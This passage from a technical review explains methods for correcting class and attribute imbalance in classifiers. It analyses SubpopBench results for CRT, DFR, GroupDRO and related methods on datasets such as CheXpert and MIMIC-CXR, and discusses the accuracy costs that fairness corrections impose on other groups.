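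Kini and colleagues extend the earlier result about weights, proving that neither ω nor ι affects the boundary in the limit for linear classifiers trained on data that a linear boundary can separate. The ratio of the two Δ values sets how much further the boundary lies from one class than from the other. Suppose the closest training readings to the boundary are +0.6 for an ill patient and −0.6 for a healthy one. Without adjustment, or with any choice of weights, the boundary ends up at 0. If Δ is 1/3 for ill patients and 1 for healthy ones, the boundary moves to −0.3, which is three times as far from the ill patient's reading as from the healthy patient's.

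The same adjustment can hurt the rare class at the start of training. When all scores are 0, each example's influence on the model is proportional to its Δ, so an ill patient with a Δ of 1/3 has only a third of the normal influence. An additive term can offset this, which is the reason for combining the two.

A simulation with 100 examples, a tenth of them from the rare class, agreed with the theory. When models had enough features to separate the classes, additive adjustments did not change the average class error compared with no correction, while multiplicative adjustments lowered it.

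The version for groups gives a larger margin to whichever group the designer chooses, and it needs attribute labels only during training. Like the other adjustments, it moves a boundary without directly correcting the representation. In practice, reweighting often does work in large networks, probably because designers stop training when validation results are best, well before the limit the theorem describes.

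### SubpopBench, the main comparison

Yang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, SubpopBench, is the broadest side-by-side test of these corrections. They trained more than 10,000 models, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the combination that did best on validation data and repeated it three times.

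To find out which part of a network needs correcting, they balanced the representation stage and the last-layer stage separately, then averaged the results over datasets with the same main type of shift. The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with ordinary training:

| | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
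| Balancing the last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Balancing the representation | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training learns good enough features for the first two types of shift, but that attribute imbalance needs better ones. If so, the hospital could correct for a shortage of ill patients by retraining one layer, but would have to retrain the whole network to correct for a shortage of portable images.

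This conclusion depends on what the methods were balancing. In the benchmark's headline setting, nobody knows the attributes in either the training or the validation data, so methods designed for groups have to treat each class as a group. Balancing classes cannot change the share of a rare attribute, as the weights for the X-ray datasets show. It should help only where the classes are uneven. The results for CRT, which rebalances the last layer, fit that expectation:

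| Dataset | Label entropy | Ordinary training | Last layer balanced by class | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.47 | 41.7% | 74.6% | +32.9 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 57.6% | 69.6% | +12.0 |
| CivilComments | 0.67 | 63.2% | 67.8% | +4.6 |
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 69.1% | 76.3% | +7.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 | 68.6% | 68.1% | −0.5 |
| NICO++ | 0.98 | 35.0% | 33.3% | −1.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.99 | 82.1% | 83.1% | +1.0 |
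| MultiNLI | 0.99 | 66.4% | 65.4% | −1.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 1.00 | 76.8% | 78.2% | +1.4 |

(The two accuracy columns give worst-group accuracy. The other three datasets are missing because the study's summary figures for them contradict its detailed tables. For MIMICNotes with known attributes, for example, ordinary training scores 83.1% in one and 18.7% in the other. Averages over all the datasets may therefore be unreliable too.)

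The four datasets with clearly imbalanced classes gained between 4.6 and 32.9 points, while the five with nearly balanced classes gained or lost less than 2 points. MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but balanced classes, gained only 1 point. Much of the 8.1-point gain under "spurious correlation" may therefore come from the class imbalance in Waterbirds and CelebA.

The contrast is clearest between the two chest X-ray archives, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They share the same task and the same six attribute groups defined by race and sex, but the labels split about 90:10 in CheXpert and 60:40 in MIMIC-CXR. DFR raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, ordinary training scored 68.6% and the best of all the methods scored 68.7%.

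The improvement on CheXpert looks mostly like a change of threshold. In a second set of runs, where the validation data did include attributes, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by a similar amount, but AUROC rose only from 85.4% to 86.0%. The model ranked patients about as well as before, but its decision threshold had shifted. Correcting the threshold for a known class prior would probably have achieved much of the same gain without retraining.

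Not every adjustment for rare classes worked. Balanced softmax, which builds the class frequencies into the training loss, reached 73.8% on CheXpert. LDAM, which uses an additive term to give rare classes a larger margin, scored 36.0%, worse than ordinary training.

Class balancing can also leave a model relying on an attribute. On CXRMultisite, where the hospital largely predicts the label, ordinary training produced a model that classified every patient as healthy. GroupDRO, with the classes as its groups, raised balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 90.4%. But adjusted accuracy, which averages over the four class-hospital cells, was still only 50.2%, and accuracy on the worst cell was 0%. A model that diagnosed pneumonia purely from the hospital would have almost exactly these scores, because it would classify about 90% of each class correctly but get every patient in two of the cells wrong.

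### What survives when the attributes are known

The appendices to SubpopBench repeat the comparison with attributes available in both the training and the validation data, so that each method can balance cells. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| | Ordinary training | Last layer only (CRT) | Resampling | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 71.0% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 76.0% |
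| MetaShift | 82.6% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues mark two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and MultiNLI, as having attribute imbalance alone. GroupDRO improved results on them by 5.5 and 9.2 points respectively, which contradicts the finding that existing methods hardly help with attribute imbalance. That finding mainly shows that a method cannot correct for imbalance in an attribute it has no information about.

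The results still support a weaker version of the idea that attribute imbalance needs a better representation. On both datasets, resampling while training the whole network did better than resampling while training only the last layer, but only by 0.9 and 1.6 points. DFR left MIMIC-CXR at 68.9% and raised MultiNLI only to 68.5%. GroupDRO's larger lead is harder to interpret because the method differs from CRT both in how it sets the weights and in which layers it trains.

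These figures are also a best case, because in this setting the researchers used the test set to pick the best model for every method, including ordinary training. Neither dataset is a pure example of attribute imbalance. In MultiNLI, negation words are correlated with contradictions, so balancing the cells breaks that correlation as well as making negation more common. The link between attribute and label is weaker in MIMIC-CXR, but balancing its cells also gives every group the same rate of illness, and some of the gain may come from that change.

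Attribute labels add little on CheXpert. The best result with them was 76.0%, compared with 75.8% without them, so balancing the classes had already achieved nearly everything these methods could. On CelebA, however, attribute labels raised DFR's result from 73.7% to 90.4%, because blond men are a rare combination that class labels alone cannot identify.

Waterbirds is a misleading exception. DFR reached 89.0% there without attribute labels, compared with 76.3% for CRT. But DFR retrains on the validation images, in which Sagawa and colleagues had placed each type of bird equally often on land and water, so it could learn from balanced backgrounds without needing the labels.

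### When nobody has labelled the groups

Some methods try to infer missing group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model, assumes that the examples it gets wrong belong to a minority, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a biased model alongside the main one and uses it to reweight the main model's training examples. In SubpopBench's headline setting, JTT raised worst-group accuracy to 60.4% on CheXpert, but both methods did worse than ordinary training on MIMIC-CXR, with 64.9% for JTT and 62.2% for LfF. A model's mistakes don't reliably identify a rare attribute if many of the misclassified examples are difficult or mislabelled ones from the majority.

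*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) groups examples using the network's representation while the network is still learning it. It computes a prototype for each class, the average direction of that class's examples in the representation. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. A cow on a beach, for instance, might be closer to the camel prototype than a cow in a field is.

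The method splits the training data at the median margin and penalises the network if the best classifier differs between the two halves. It then freezes each saved version of the network, fits a new last layer on balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy after refitting. Choosing before refitting could discard a network that has good features but a poor last layer.

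The method's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The results for earlier methods were taken from publications that used their own protocols, so some of the difference may come from how the experiments were run. The method also needs attribute labels for the validation data, so it reduces the labelling work without removing it.

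All four benchmarks in that study involved shortcuts such as background or gender. The method's theory shows that low margins can identify examples that conflict with a shortcut. A portable X-ray that is unusual but doesn't conflict with a shortcut might have a margin no lower than average. Even if every portable image had a low margin, and only 10% of images were portable, a half of the data that contained them all would still be mostly fixed-scanner images.

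Clustering is another way to infer groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, from October 2026, applies it to TabPFN, a model that predicts labels for new rows of a table by comparing them with labelled ones. TabPFN gives each labelled row an attention weight, and the probability of a label is the total weight on rows with that label. The method clusters the rows within each class, treats each cluster as a group, and uses GroupDRO to adjust how TabPFN distributes its attention, changing only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model).

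In a simulation, two majority groups each made up 45% of the training rows and two minority groups 5% each. All four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% on average over the groups but only about 31% on the worst one. The median share of attention that went to rows from the same group was:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test rows from a majority group | 97% | 64% |
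| Test rows from a minority group | 23% | 56% |

Before the change, TabPFN predicted labels for minority rows mainly from other groups' rows. After the change, worst-group accuracy improved in the simulation and on average over five real benchmarks, although the representation stayed fixed. This is consistent with SubpopBench's evidence for correcting the representation, because TabPFN learned its representation from large numbers of synthetic tables, so the imbalance in the new table could not have damaged it.

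SubpopBench has similar evidence for images. Yang and colleagues started one type of network from three different sets of pretrained weights and then trained it in the ordinary way, with no correction:

| Pretraining data | Waterbirds | CheXpert | CheXpert, last layer balanced by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million images | 49.4% | 40.4% | 71.5% |
| 14 million images | 69.9% | 47.5% | 71.3% |
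| 3.6 billion images | 82.7% | 52.5% | 71.3% |

Better pretraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 33 points without using group information. On CheXpert, it helped much less than balancing the classes, and it added nothing once the classes were balanced. Pretraining can help with rare kinds of image, but it does not remove the effect of a 90:10 class imbalance.

### The cost to other groups

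A correction can raise the worst group's accuracy by making the model worse for the other groups. In the earlier example of a portable scanner that adds 1 to every reading, the shared threshold was 0.08 when portable images made up 10% of the data. Raising it to 0.5, which gives the best worst-group accuracy, produces about 6 more correct results on the portable scanner and about 25 fewer on the fixed one for every 1,000 patients. Giving the model the scanner type as an input would improve accuracy on the portable scanner without lowering it on the fixed one.

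In SubpopBench, the cost depended on both the dataset and the method. These results are for known attributes:

| | Worst group | Overall accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR: ordinary training | 68.9% | 78.2% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| MIMIC-CXR: last layer only (CRT) | 71.0% | 78.5% | 77.7% | 85.4% |
| MIMIC-CXR: resampling | 71.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 85.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR: GroupDRO | 74.4% | 76.9% | 76.7% | 83.7% |
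| MultiNLI: ordinary training | 66.8% | 80.9% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| MultiNLI: resampling | 72.3% | 77.2% | 77.6% | 90.9% |
| MultiNLI: GroupDRO | 76.0% | 81.1% | 80.8% | 93.7% |
| CheXpert: ordinary training | 50.2% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.8% |
| CheXpert: GroupDRO | 74.5% | 78.9% | 78.4% | 86.0% |

On MIMIC-CXR, retraining the last layer improved all four measures, with a gain of 2 points for the worst group. GroupDRO raised the worst group's accuracy further, but average accuracy across the dataset's 12 cells fell by 0.5 points, or 6 points in total. Since the worst cell gained at least 5.5 points, the other 11 must have lost at least 11.5 points between them, an average of about 1 point each. The AUROC also fell, so the model became worse at ranking patients.

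On MultiNLI, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points without lowering average accuracy, while resampling raised it less and lowered average accuracy by nearly 4 points. Helping the worst group therefore does not always require losing accuracy elsewhere, and such a loss can be a reason to try another method.

On CheXpert, overall accuracy fell by 8 points while adjusted accuracy rose by 6, the usual trade-off when correcting for a rare class. The lower of the two classes' precisions also fell, from 37.6% to 28.3%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such corrections could cause more harm than they prevent where overall accuracy matters most. They also note earlier work showing that when a dataset has several spurious attributes, making a model rely less on one can make it rely more on another.

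Somebody gains in all these cases, so none of them is "levelling down" in the strict sense, which means making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Worst-group training does not reward levelling down, but Diana and colleagues pointed out that requiring equal accuracy can make it necessary. In the earlier example of a portable scanner with blurry images, equal accuracy would mean lowering the fixed scanner's accuracy from 84.1% to 69.1%.

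### Correcting the shares before adding a constraint

Fairness constraints sometimes appear to improve accuracy instead of reducing it. Asiaee and Aryan show that this can result from a poor baseline. In their healthcare example, the minority is more common in use than in the training data, so ordinary training optimizes for the wrong mixture of groups. A constraint such as demographic parity can give the minority more weight in training and so partly correct the mixture by accident.

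They split the difference in loss between a constrained model and an ordinary one into three parts:

difference = estimation error of the constrained model + price of fairness − excess loss of the ordinary model

The price of fairness is how much the best possible loss rises when the model has to satisfy the constraint, so it is never negative. The excess loss is how much higher the ordinary model's loss is than that of the best unconstrained model. Suppose the loss on the population where the models are used is 0.30 for the ordinary model, 0.28 for the constrained model and 0.26 for an unconstrained model with well-chosen group weights. The constraint seems to reduce the loss by 0.02 if the comparison is with the ordinary model, but it increases the loss by 0.02 relative to the properly weighted one.

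Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend first correcting the group shares, using a weight between the training share and the deployment share, and only then measuring how much a fairness constraint lowers accuracy. This advice assumes that the examples within each group are representative. If some ill patients are missing from one group, as in Blum and Stangl's model, changing the group's total weight does not restore the right proportion of ill patients, and an equal-opportunity constraint can itself improve accuracy.
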